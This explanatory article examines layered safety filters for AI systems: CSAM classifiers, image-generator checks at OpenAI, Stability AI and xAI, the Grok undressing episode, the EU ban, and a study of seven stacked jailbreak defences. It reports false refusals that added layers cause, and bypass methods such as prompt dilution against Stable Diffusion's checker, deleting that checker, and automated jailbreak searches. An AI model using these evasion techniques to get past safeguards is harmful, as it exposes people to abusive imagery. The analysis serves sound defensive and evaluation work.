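Operators have had very little evidence for choosing a classifier or a threshold. François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) wrote in April, in *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, that companies use these classifiers widely but nobody can say how well they work. They had seen organisations give up on such tools because they couldn't evaluate them.

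The law makes evaluation harder. Possessing CSAM is a crime in most countries, so researchers can't collect a test set the way Mo and colleagues did for RouteGuard. OpenAI says it is illegal in the United States even to test a model's safeguards by trying to make it produce CSAM.

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI released its own classifier, announced in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. It looks for possible CSAM in both photographic and AI-generated images. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*, the classifier's risk scores help reviewers decide what to look at first, and OpenAI says it is the first broadly available classifier of this kind with a separate signal for whether an image may be AI-generated. NCMEC helped develop it and gave OpenAI controlled access to data from past cases for training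 and testing.

The classifier is free to approved organisations, which must have a way to review what it flags and report it to NCMEC. This condition means that a person checks flagged material before it is reported. It also keeps the tool from people who might use it for other purposes.

OpenAI's main result is a smaller workload for reviewers. In Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), the company estimates that on images uploaded by users, the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. It also says a flagged image was about twice as likely to show abuse, which follows from the first figure. If the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 100 showed abuse, the new one would flag 520 and find the same 100, so the share would rise from 10% to about 19%.

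Nearly halving the number of harmful or private images that staff have to look at is a real improvement. But the comparison includes no miss rate for either tool, and the two may have found different abusive images even though they found the same number. It therefore doesn't show how they would perform together as layers of one filter.

Three companies also tested the classifier before its release:

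- Reviewers at fal, which hosts image and video generators, confirmed 72% of its high-confidence flags as new CSAM.
- At invideo AI, a video generator, one in four flagged cases led to a ban.
- SafetyKit, which sells moderation software, found that it detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children.

The first two figures give some indication of how often a flag is right, but they aren't comparable. The 72% covers only high-confidence flags, and a company can ban someone for breaking its rules without having found CSAM. SafetyKit's figure is 90% recall on one type of image. An operator would need both a miss rate and a false alarm rate to compare this classifier with another at equal strictness, and none of the three figures comes with both.

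OpenAI (2026) published more detail in a model card, a document that describes how a model was built and tested. ROOST, which helped OpenAI launch the classifier, says this is the first model card for a CSAM classifier. According to the card, the classifier performs worse on images of the youngest children, and OpenAI hasn't tested it on video.

A classifier that looks precise on a test set can be much less precise in use, because abuse images are rare there. A classifier that caught 85% of abuse images and wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless ones would be right in 99.9% of its flags on a test set with equal numbers of each. On a service where 100 of ten million uploads showed abuse, fewer than 1% of its flags would be right, and reviewers would spend nearly all their time on users' harmless pictures.

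The most worrying result in the card is a difference between groups of children. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, report that the main signal flagged 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5–90.3% for the other racial groups. The miss rate was therefore 38.7% for one group and between 9.7% and 15.5% for the others, or roughly two and a half to four times as high. They praise OpenAI for publishing the figures. (François, one of the authors, works at ROOST.)

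If the test images resemble real ones, the classifier performs poorly on this group of images, and a good average would hide that. Hash matching would still find known images of these children, but no other automated layer would catch new ones that the classifier missed. A second classifier would help only if it did better on the same images. Rodriguez and colleagues expect similar biases in other companies' classifiers, which don't have public model cards. But they think a classifier trained on different data, such as the British government's database of abuse images, would probably perform differently. An operator choosing a second classifier should therefore ask for its results on this group before looking at its average.

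In its card, OpenAI calls for shared, independent tests of CSAM detectors, and ROOST has started a research project on their accuracy. No such tests exist yet, so nearly all the evidence for this classifier comes from the company that made it and partners who agreed to try it.

### A father's photographs for a doctor

Human reviewers are supposed to catch the classifier's false alarms, but they can miss them, as in a case that Kashmir Hill reported in the New York Times in August 2022.

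In February 2021, a father in San Francisco noticed painful swelling in his toddler's genital area. A nurse asked the family to send photographs before a video appointment, and the doctor who saw them prescribed antibiotics. The father's phone had automatically copied the photographs to his Google account. Two days after he took them, Google disabled the account for harmful content that might be illegal.

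The photographs were new, so no hash list could have contained them. Google's classifier flagged them, and its human reviewers didn't recognise the mistake. Google reported the father to NCMEC, and the San Francisco police investigated and obtained a warrant for the contents of his account. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred. Google still refused to restore the account, and the father lost years of email and photographs, as well as the phone number he had through Google. Hill found a second father, in Houston, who had gone through much the same thing and had also been cleared by the police.

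Google told Hill that it had consulted paediatricians so that its reviewers could recognise medical images, and that the reviewers had seen no rash or redness in these photographs. The reviewers were looking for a medical explanation in the pictures, but the best evidence of one was the nurse's request and the doctor's prescription. Google also said that a later review of the San Francisco account had found a video it considered a problem.

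A classifier and a person are about as different as two layers can be, but here they made the same mistake because both judged the photographs without the information that explained them. Training the reviewer better or adding a second one might not have helped much if each saw only the photographs.

The reviewers' average error rate could hide this. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 10,000 harmless images, of which 20 are medical photographs. If reviewers wrongly confirm half of the medical photographs but only one in 10,000 of the other images, the operator will report about ten medical photographs and one other image. The reviewers would be right about 99.9% of the harmless images, but nearly all the people it wrongly reported would be parents who had followed medical advice.

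Unlike the first two layers, the police could read the father's messages and see why he had taken the photographs, so their check could correct a mistake that both layers had made. But their check came after the report and required a search of his private data. If a company gave its reviewers the same access for every flag, they would read the private messages of many innocent people.

An appeal is a less intrusive way to get the missing context, because the user chooses what to show. The father appealed and explained his son's infection, but Google rejected the appeal without giving a reason. OpenAI's new warnings in ChatGPT are more forgiving of attempts to find abusive material. When the system flags an attempt, it removes the conversation and pauses the account for 24 hours. Repeated violations lead to longer restrictions, account closure or a report to the authorities. For uploaded CSAM,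 the policy OpenAI described in 2025 is still an immediate ban and a report, so a parent in the same position would depend on the reviewer judging the image correctly.

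## Filters around image generators

In the Google case, the classifier judged existing photographs. An image generator makes new pictures, so hash matching can rarely catch them, but its operator can check at more points: the prompt, any photograph the user uploads, and the finished image. The operator can also train the model to refuse. Stability AI, OpenAI and xAI guarded their generators in very different ways.

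### Stable Diffusion's one checker

In August 2022, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download. It came with a single filter, which checked only the finished image. The developers didn't document how the filter worked, so Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) reverse-engineered it from the public code in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*.

The checker uses CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP turns a picture or a phrase into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and gives similar embeddings to a picture and a phrase that describes it. The checker compares the finished image's embedding $e$ with the stored embeddings $c_1$ to $c_{17}$ of 17 forbidden phrases, using cosine similarity:

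$$\cos(e,c_i)=\frac{e\cdot c_i}{\lVert e\rVert\,\lVert c_i\rVert}$$

The result is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. If the result for any phrase exceeds that phrase's threshold, the user gets a black picture. Three further phrases describe children. If an image is close to one of these, the checker becomes stricter by lowering all 17 thresholds.

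Stability AI's code contained the embeddings but not the phrases. Rando and colleagues recovered the phrases by embedding a long list of candidate words and looking for matches. They found 15 of the 17 exactly and very close matches for the other two. All 17 concerned nudity or sex, so the checker did not screen for violence, gore or realistic pictures of real people. It passed even violent images of children, because the phrases about children only made it stricter about sex.

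Any of the 17 comparisons can block an image, so they resemble a veto stack. But they all use the same embedding, so one trick, which Rando and colleagues call prompt dilution, can weaken all of them. Asking for a naked man on a billboard above a street, instead of just a naked man, got an explicit image past the checker about half the time.

Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, one for nudity and one for everything else, and the threshold was 0.8. A plain nude might have the embedding (3, 1). Its similarity to pure nudity would be 3/√10, or about 0.95, and the checker would block it. If the same nude appeared on a billboard, the embedding might be (3, 4). The similarity would drop to 3/5, or 0.6, and the image would pass even though its nudity number was still 3.

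The checker also blocked 8 of 15 harmless images of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, but none when the researchers replaced his name with Joe Biden's or Penelope Cruz's.

The model ran on the user's own computer, and the checker was a separate step after the image was finished, so users could delete the checker and still have a working generator. The developers had added it only three days before the public release. It could still protect people from explicit images they hadn't asked for, and companies could leave it on in their own apps. But for someone determined to make such images, its miss rate was effectively 100%, and a second detector would not have helped, because the same person could delete both. Rando and colleagues thought that removing sexual material from the training data would probably work much better than any output filter.

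### What OpenAI's chat model adds

OpenAI runs its image generators on its own computers, so users can't remove the filter. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes a series of checks around GPT-4o's image generator, each of which can block the image. The chat model reads the request first and can refuse it. If it passes the request on, text and image classifiers can block the prompt. Classifiers for child sexual abuse material and a reasoning model trained on OpenAI's policies then check the generated image before the user sees it.

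OpenAI tested the prompt and output checks together, with and without the chat model's refusals.

| Test prompts | Unsafe output, checks only | Unsafe output, with chat refusals | False refusals, checks only | False refusals, with chat refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From human red-teamers | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| From automated red-teaming | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Based on real-world use | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

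On prompts written by human red-teamers, the chat model stopped about a third of the unsafe output that the checks had missed, but it more than doubled the false refusals. On prompts based on real-world use, it stopped only about 4% of the remaining unsafe output and added very few false refusals. The three sets contain different mixtures of requests, which may be why the set based on real-world use has the highest rate of unsafe output.

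Most of the added false refusals involved violent, abusive and hateful imagery. In the human red-teamers' data, the chat model cut unsafe output in this category from 8.6% to 4.8%, while false refusals rose from 8.3% to 20.5%. For erotic content, unsafe output fell from 2.9% to 2.1% and false refusals rose from 8.8% to 11.6%. OpenAI generally allows violence in art and fiction but tries to block some photorealistic gore. A chat model must predict from the request which of these the image will show, whereas the output check classifies the image itself.

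OpenAI published no results for the chat model alone, so readers can't work out how much the prompt and output checks add. The figures also don't show whether stricter checks would have done as well as the extra layer.

### Checking the words and checking the picture

A year later, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reported how often the prompt check and the image check miss the same things. OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden images, ran them through the model, and used an automated grader to identify the images that broke its policy. It then tested each check on every violating case. The new model also has a thinking mode, in which it reasons and can search the web before generating an image.

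| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images that broke the policy | 685 of 3,112 | 464 of 6,944 |
| Image check missed | 87 (12.7%) | 107 (23.1%) |
| Prompt check missed | 156 (22.8%) | 242 (52.2%) |
| Both missed | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Both would miss if independent | about 20 | about 56 |

These two layers fail almost independently. The correlation ρ between their misses is about 0.08 in standard mode and 0.02 in thinking mode, compared with an average of 0.39 among the language models that Kohli tested as judges. In standard mode, the prompt check caught 60 of the 87 images that the image check missed, or 69%, close to its 77% rate on all the forbidden images. This is probably because one check analyzes text and the other analyzes a picture. An innocent-sounding request can produce a forbidden image, and the problem with an image can be hard to see even when the request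 was obviously bad.

The true overlap may be larger, because an image counts as forbidden only if the grader labels it forbidden. An image that the grader and both checks missed wouldn't appear in the table. OpenAI gave no false refusal rates for this test.

Forbidden images that the filter would have let through made up 0.8% of the images in thinking mode, hardly any improvement on 0.9% in standard mode. Thinking mode produced forbidden images far less often (6.7% of the time, against 22.0%) because the model turns many bad requests into safe pictures. But the filter was worse at catching the 464 forbidden images that remained. If they had been as easy to catch as those from standard mode, about 18 would have got past both checks; in fact 58 did.

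The model's training and the filter behind it seem to have stopped many of the same requests. The thinking model may also add harmful details that weren't in the prompt, which would explain why the prompt check did so badly.

How much protection comes from the model and how much from the filter depends on the type of harm. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, one of the new models responded with a safe image to 90% of the adversarial political prompts but only 10% of the sexual ones. Of the sexual prompts that didn't end in a safe image, the filter blocked all but about one in 170, which led to a forbidden image that a user would have seen. For prompts about crime and other wrongdoing, the equivalent figure was more than one in five. The filter is clearly much better at recognising sexual content than, for example, instructions for a theft.

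### Children, real people and consent

Some rules depend on who is in the picture. When OpenAI launched the GPT-4o image generator, it didn't let users edit photographs of real children, so it needed a classifier to recognise them. The classifier found 97% of the 1,113 photorealistic images of children in a test. However, one in five of the images it labelled as children showed something else, and it recognised only 78% of the photorealistic adults. OpenAI had set it to treat doubtful cases as children. An adult who looks young might therefore be unable to edit a picture of herself, but that is a fairly small drawback compared with the benefit of protecting children.

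OpenAI's earlier DALL·E generators tried to block every image of adult public figures. Its newer generator allowed these images unless the person opted out, but still banned erotic and other harmful ones.

Video needs more checks. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2*, the filter for the video generator of that name examined the prompt, the frames, a transcript of the sound and a written description of the scene. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* states that, at launch, the company restricted uploads of all videos and of photographs showing realistic people, and set stricter thresholds for content involving minors. SecurityBrief UK reports that OpenAI later let users animate photographs of friends and family if they declared that those people had consented.

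A detector can't tell from a photograph whether the person in it consented. The declaration gives OpenAI a reason to punish users who lie, but it doesn't stop them from lying. A ban on sexual images of any real person is easier to enforce, because the filter has to recognise only a real person and a sexual edit. Even that can require both the image and the prompt, since a photograph of a woman in a coat is harmless and "take off the coat" could refer to a drawing. For Images 2.5, OpenAI added a check that reads the uploaded image and the prompt together to catch malicious edits, much as Anthropic's exchange classifier reads an answer together with its prompt.

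### Grok in January 2026

Around the new year, users of the social network X were publicly asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from 25 December to 1 January. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* (2026) reports that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire". Of these, 81% showed people presenting as women, and 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger, as estimated by Google's Gemini model. The 53% gives an idea of the scale, but it isn't a count of abusive images, because some of the people may have asked for pictures of themselves.

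X's safety team first announced that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). X then limited image creation and editing to paying subscribers, as Sky News' *Ofcom welcomes Grok sexualised image restrictions and says investigation 'ongoing'* (2026) reports. The threat could only lead to punishment after an image had been made, and subscribers could still request the same images as before.

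On 14 January, xAI, the company that makes Grok, restricted image editing for all users (Muvija M, *UK regulator says its X deepfake probe will continue*, 2026). X said the restriction applied to editing pictures of real people in revealing clothes such as bikinis (McCaffrey, *Ofcom STILL investigating X's AI chatbot*, 2026). This was the first of these steps to act on the request itself.

The announcements don't name any detectors, so it isn't clear whether Grok's filter failed to catch these requests in December or had no rule against them. The AI Forensics study doesn't settle this either. Its author saw no apparent guardrails against fake images of politicians, but someone who sees only the output can't tell whether there is no filter or a weak one.

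The January restriction didn't fully work. Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images even when the user said the subject hadn't consented (reported in The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*, 2026).

Regulators have been slower than the company. Ofcom, the British media regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. In October it was still gathering evidence and had made no finding on illegal content, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It had found a flaw that sometimes let unverified accounts see pornography behind an age check. X fixed the flaw, which wasn't directly related to the reports about Grok. If Ofcom decides that X broke the law, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The UK's Information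 Commissioner's Office also opened an investigation, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*. The European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents on Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*.

### A detector built in an hour

Two weeks after xAI's change, Dave Willner, who has worked on content moderation for nearly two decades, argued in *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale* (2026) that the problem had never been technically hard. He described what he wanted to block, supplied real requests from X, and had a working detector in about an hour. The detector reads the prompt and flags requests to undress or sexualise a real person in an existing photograph, including one-word commands, euphemisms and requests in several languages. It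 ignores requests for new images of fictional characters.

The detector runs on CoPE, a 9-billion-parameter model that classifies text according to a policy the operator writes. The operator can change what the detector blocks by editing the policy, without retraining the model.

Willner co-founded Zentropi, which offers this tool, so he has an interest in the claim. He says the detector performs well on the examples from X but gives no miss rate or false refusal rate. He hadn't tried it on a second dataset, where he expected it to do somewhat worse. The hour covers only drafting and refining the policy. He spent longer than that experimenting with a software agent that found the example requests, and a platform would still have to test the detector and connect it to its product.

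He also notes that users barely tried to hide what they wanted. That made the detector easy to build, but users were probably this open because nothing was stopping them. Once a filter blocked the obvious requests, some people would look for wording it missed.

Even so, a mediocre detector would have helped a great deal in December, because harmful requests were common. When they are rare, most of a filter's blocks can be mistakes. If 300 of every 1,000 image requests were attempts to undress someone, a detector that caught 80% of those and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest would block 240 abusive requests and 35 others. About 87% of its blocks would be right.

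Willner concludes that platforms which fail to prevent this harm have decided not to. For the first weeks of the Grok case, the evidence mostly supports him. OpenAI had described layered safeguards against sexual deepfakes nine months earlier, and xAI introduced a restriction nine days after Ofcom first wrote to X. Willner also says that by late January xAI was blocking these requests only where the law required it. If so, xAI could have blocked them in other countries too.

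The Reuters finding is harder to interpret. Grok may have had a detector that missed those requests, and a second layer checking the finished image could then have caught some of them. Or xAI may still have allowed part of what Reuters asked for. Measuring the miss rate against a published policy would show which explanation is right. More layers would help only if a detector missed the requests, not if the policy allowed them. Similarly, adding detectors built from the same 17 phrases to Stable Diffusion would not have blocked a violent image.

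### The European ban

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds two bans to the AI Act, so as of 2 December 2026 the companies no longer make this decision alone in the European Union. One ban covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. The other covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

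A company may not offer a system made for either purpose. It also may not offer a general system if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. People and organisations that use a system break the ban only if they use it in order to make such material.

The regulation doesn't prescribe an architecture. Its preamble lists measures that could count, such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, checking prompts and using content classifiers. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely, taking into account foreseeable attempts to circumvent them. A company that has several layers but hasn't measured how well they work might therefore find it harder to defend itself than one with a single well-tested detector.

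The ban doesn't cover realistic pictures in which the intimate parts stay hidden, so many of the bikini images from the Grok scandal would probably fall outside it. How it applies to a generator like Stable Diffusion is also unclear. The ban on general systems applies only if people can get the forbidden images without a "significant technical modification", and deleting a few lines of code hardly seems significant. But under the preamble, the corrective measures a provider has to take also depend on how it released the system, with open-source releases given as an example. The European Commission's draft guidelines on the bans are open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

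Companies that break the rules face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about undressing apps on their services. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* reports that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible that day. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed the authorities meant to enforce the AI Act.

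## Seven stacked safeguards tested separately and together

Testing each layer of a filter separately may not show how well the whole filter works. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested seven safeguards around a chatbot one at a time, in selected pairs and all together. The attacker adapted its prompts to whichever defence it faced instead of using a fixed set.

### The seven layers

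| Layer | What it does |
|---|---|
| Likelihood filter | Blocks prompts with a stretch of text that the protected model finds very improbable |
| Text statistic | Blocks prompts with an unusual mix of characters or words, without using a model |
| Guard model | Checks the prompt and the answer against a safety policy, using 8 billion parameters |
| Middle probe | Reads the protected model's activations halfway through its calculation |
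| Early probe | Reads the activations near the start |
| Refusal prompt | Adds fixed instructions that encourage the model to refuse |
| Copy vote | Runs the model on four slightly scrambled copies of the prompt and goes with the majority, whether that is to answer or to refuse |

The refusal prompt and the copy vote change how the model responds instead of flagging content, and this matters for false refusals. The other five safeguards are ordinary detectors. Together the seven form a veto stack. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the likelihood filter, the text statistic and both probes to block 1% of 805 ordinary instructions.

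The main tests protected Vicuna-7B, an open model with weak safety training. The researchers chose a weak model because they could compare the layers' failures only if the layers sometimes failed. They took 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, and searched automatically for prompts that would get the model to answer them. They ran the search three times per request against each layer and against the model with no safeguards, making 300 attempts in each case. A language model then judged whether the answers were harmful.

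With no safeguards, the search succeeded 74% of the time. The guard model cut this to 3%, and the copy vote cut it to 65%. Against each of the other five layers, the search succeeded between 72% and 75% of the time, no measurable improvement over having no safeguards.

Some of those five had done much better in easier tests. The middle probe blocked 89 of the 100 harmful requests in their original wording, but none of the prompts the search produced. The likelihood filter blocked every prompt from an older kind of attack, but none from this one.

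### Three questions about a stack

The obvious way to find out whether two layers fail together is to attack each one and compare the requests that got through. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that this answers only one of three questions:

- Are the same harmful requests reachable past each layer, if the attacker can write a new prompt for each?
- Do two layers miss the same prompt?
- What gets past the whole stack when someone attacks it as a whole?

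Testing layers separately can give a different result from testing them together. Suppose someone wants a phishing email. One wording gets past the probe but not the guard model, and another gets past the guard model but not the probe. Each layer can then be bypassed for this request, although neither wording gets past both. An attacker who targets both layers together might still find a third wording that does.

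These questions are easy to confuse. Alotaibi and Ahmed admit that an earlier version of their paper described the layers as failing on the same inputs, when they had measured only whether the same requests were reachable.

### Are the same requests reachable past each layer?

For each pair of layers, the researchers calculated the correlation between the lists of requests that got through. Among the 15 pairs without the guard model, it ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, which taken alone suggests a serious shared weakness.

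But separate runs of the search tend to succeed on the same requests even when the model has no safeguards that could share a weakness. The lists of successful requests from these runs had an average correlation of 0.620. Each run succeeded on about 74 of the 100 requests, so this correlation means that two runs both succeeded on about 67, compared with the 55 expected if the runs were unrelated.

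No pair of layers clearly exceeded that baseline. Five pairs were above it by at most 0.026, but the baseline varied between 0.564 and 0.658 depending on which two runs the researchers compared.

Most of the correlation between the layers' failures arises because some requests are harder to get answered than others, whichever layer is in place, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model of difficult inputs. When the researchers controlled for how often each request succeeded against the unprotected model, the average correlation fell 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. Using a second method, they attributed 83% of the correlation to difficulty.

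The same search produces about as much overlap with no layers present, so this experiment can't show that similarities between the layers caused the overlap. The layers' correlation was still near 0.6, whereas independent layers would have a correlation near zero, so the result isn't evidence that they fail independently.

For several pairs, the result of the comparison was almost inevitable. If neither layer in a pair blocks anything the search produces, searching against each one is in effect another run against an unprotected model, so the two searches should have a correlation of about 0.62 however similar the layers are. The experiment could have revealed a shared blind spot only between layers that each blocked some of what the search produced.

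The guard model's correlations with the other layers were much lower, between 0.01 and 0.11, but that isn't evidence of diversity either. The guard model's miss rate was 3% and the likelihood filter's was 72%, and two layers with rates that far apart can't have a correlation above about 0.11. The researchers measured 0.11 for this pair, so the filter seems to have missed every request that the guard model missed.

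### Do two layers miss the same prompt?

Alotaibi and Ahmed collected the final prompts from eight searches, one against each of the seven layers and one against the unprotected model. They then ran all 800 prompts through every layer and through the unprotected model.

| Layer | Prompts blocked | Prompts that got the model's usual answer | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 800 | 73.5% |
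| Likelihood filter | 0 | 800 | 73.5% |
| Early probe | 0 | 800 | 73.5% |
| Text statistic | 7 | 793 | 72.8% |
| Middle probe | 30 | 770 | 71.1% |
| Refusal prompt | 0 | 3 | 71.3% |
| Copy vote | 0 | 0 | 57.0% |
| Guard model | 786 | 14 | 1.4% |

The likelihood filter and the early probe both passed all 800 prompts to the model, so each "failed" whenever the model gave a harmful answer and "succeeded" whenever it refused. Their results therefore had a correlation of exactly 1, which could be mistaken for evidence that the two have identical blind spots. The text statistic and the middle probe were nearly as inactive, and their results had correlations of 0.98 and 0.94 with those of the unprotected model.

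Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore recommend including the unprotected model in every such comparison. A layer whose results match the unprotected model's contributes nothing, and its correlation with another layer is not evidence of how the two detectors work.

The same check shows whether a layer blocks prompts that would otherwise have succeeded. The researchers repeated the test on Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses much more often. The middle probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but nearly all of them would have failed anyway, so its results had a correlation of 0.965 with the unprotected model's.

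Among the layers that changed the model's answers, the refusal prompt and the copy vote are the most informative pair. The correlation between their failures was a little over 0.4. Based on their separate rates, both layers would have failed together on about half of the prompts, allowing a harmful answer. That compares with 57% for the copy vote alone and 41% if their failures were independent. This suggests that a second active layer helps, but less than it would if the layers failed independently. The evidence is weak because the researchers ran this part of the study only once and scored each layer separately.

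### What gets past the assembled stack?

An operator can predict how a stack will perform by testing each layer separately and counting the requests that get past every layer. Alotaibi and Ahmed made this prediction for six stacks, then ran the search against each assembled stack. The table gives the share of attempts that got a harmful answer.

| Layers in the stack | Predicted from separate tests | Measured together | Best single layer |
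|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six, without the guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| Likelihood filter and text statistic | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Both probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Middle probe and refusal prompt | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Text statistic and copy vote | 59% | 66% | 65% |

The guard model accounts for so much of the full stack's blocking that comparing the stack's predicted and measured results is uninformative. Without it, the other six layers together let through 57% of attempts. That was better than the copy vote, the best of the six on its own, but less than half the predicted improvement.

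None of the four pairs beat its stronger member, but every pair included at least one layer that had left almost every prompt untouched and so could add little. The researchers didn't attack a pair in which both layers were active, such as the guard model and the copy vote, so the results don't show whether a good second layer is worth having.

The 57% attack success rate is also much higher than the 14% obtained by multiplying the six layers' separate rates. But the unprotected model already stopped about a quarter of the attempts by itself, and the multiplication counts that quarter six times. Counting it only once gives about 62%. Much of the gap between 14% and 57% therefore comes from counting the model's own refusals repeatedly.

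Comparing the stack with its best layer isn't quite fair, because the stack was stricter. On a set of harmless requests, the six layers together refused 82%, while the copy vote alone refused 20%.

### Why the prediction was too low

In all five stacks without the guard model, more attempts succeeded than the separate tests predicted, and the gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. The same thing happened on Llama-2, where the six layers let through 6% of attempts instead of the predicted 1%. Alotaibi and Ahmed think the layers interfere with each other in ways that separate tests can't detect.

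A simpler explanation for at least some of the gap is that the search depends partly on luck. It can fail against a layer on one run and succeed on the next, but the prediction counts every such failure as protection.

Two of the runs with no safeguards show how large this effect could be. In each run, 74% of requests succeeded, and about 67% succeeded in both. If we treated these runs as tests of two layers, we would predict that the layers together would let through about 67% of requests. The actual rate would be 74%, because there are no layers. That 7-point gap is about as large as the gaps for the four real pairs, which were between 7 and 9 points.

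The effect would be larger with six runs. Under a standard statistical model of how difficulty varies between requests, all six runs against the unprotected model would succeed on about 56% of requests, 18 points below the true 74%. The measured gap for the six-layer stack was 10 points. Luck in the search could therefore explain all the gaps on Vicuna without any interference between layers.

In either case, predictions based on testing each layer separately are likely to overstate how safe the stack is, so operators should test attacks against the assembled stack. But the experiment's evidence that combining the layers makes them less effective is weaker than it first appears.

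### A guard model that met a different attack

The full stack let through 7 of 300 attempts, and the guard model alone let through 9. That difference is too small to show that the other six layers added any protection. On these results, an operator might reasonably keep the guard model and drop the rest.

Alotaibi and Ahmed then repeated the single-layer tests with a different kind of automated attack. It made about 24 attempts per request, compared with 720 for the first attack, so it should have been less successful.

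| Layer | First attack succeeded | Second attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% |
| Copy vote | 65% | 19% |
| Refusal prompt | 75% | 7% |
| Middle probe | 73% | 21% |
| Early probe | 75% | 21% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% |
| Text statistic | 74% | 24% |

The second attack was less successful than the first against every layer except the guard model, where it succeeded 19% of the time, compared with 3% for the first. The second attack's smaller number of attempts can't explain that increase. It succeeded 22% of the time with no safeguards, so the guard model lowered its success rate by only three percentage points, a difference small enough to be chance.

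The refusal prompt made no difference to the first attack but cut the second from 22% to 7%. The guard model and the refusal prompt therefore each helped against the attack that the other did little to stop. This is probably the study's best evidence for combining layers, although the pattern did not show up in the correlations between pairs. It also supports Littlewood and Strigini's advice to measure each layer on each type of attack separately.

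The paper reports results for assembled stacks only under the first attack, so nobody knows how well the full stack, with both layers, would have stopped the second. The 2% figure applies to one attack method and one model.

By contrast, the comparison between pairs of layers gave the same result with both attacks. Separate runs of the second attack against the unprotected model had an average correlation of 0.296. Only one of the 15 pairs that excluded the guard model had a higher correlation, by 0.030.

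### More false refusals than any layer would cause alone

The researchers also sent 500 harmless requests through the layers. They took 100 from JailbreakBench, which provides them as counterparts to its harmful requests, and 400 from OR-Bench, the collection of harmless prompts that look harmful. They counted a request as refused if either a layer blocked it or the model declined to answer.

| Setup | JailbreakBench refusals | OR-Bench refusals |
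|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 8% | 16% |
| Guard model alone | 26% | 35% |
| Seven layers, predicted | 60% | 90% |
| Seven layers, measured | 83% | 99.5% |

The prediction counts every request that at least one layer refused when tested alone, which gives 60% for JailbreakBench. If the layers had refused requests independently, the figure would have been 81%, so they often refused the same ones. That overlap should have made the stack less annoying to use, because when any layer can block a request, correlated layers normally produce fewer false refusals in total than independent ones.

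Instead, the assembled stack refused 83%. It refused everything that any layer had refused by itself, plus 23 requests that none of them had.

Luck in the search can't explain this gap, because the harmless requests were the same every time, nobody was searching for new wordings, and the stack's rate was identical in all three runs. Interference between the layers is a much more convincing explanation here than it was for the missed attacks. For example, the refusal prompt might make the model more cautious, but not enough to refuse a question about locks. If the copy vote then scrambles some of the letters, the question might look suspicious enough for the model to refuse it.

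This kind of interference can happen only when a layer changes the prompt or the answer. If every layer just reads the same prompt and either flags it or doesn't, the stack refuses exactly the prompts that at least one layer flags, so the operator can predict its false refusals by testing each layer separately. The result is therefore a reason for caution when mixing detectors with layers that alter what the model reads, but it doesn't imply that ordinary detectors would interfere with each other.

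As with XSTest, all the rates are higher than they would be in normal use. For example, the middle probe blocked 26% of the JailbreakBench requests at the threshold meant to block 1% of ordinary instructions.

Even so, the extra layers blocked too few additional attacks on these tests to justify the added refusals. Compared with the guard model alone, the full stack reduced successful attacks from 3% to 2% but increased refusals of the JailbreakBench requests from 26% to 83%.

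### How far the results apply

The study used two older models with 7 billion parameters each, and most of its layers were weak. Alotaibi and Ahmed say their results may not apply to the most capable models or to companies' own filters. Anthropic's probe and classifier, for instance, each caught most recorded attacks alone, so combining them differs greatly from combining a likelihood filter with a text statistic that rarely blocks anything. The study also tested only single prompts, so it can't show how a stack would handle an attack that develops over a conversation.

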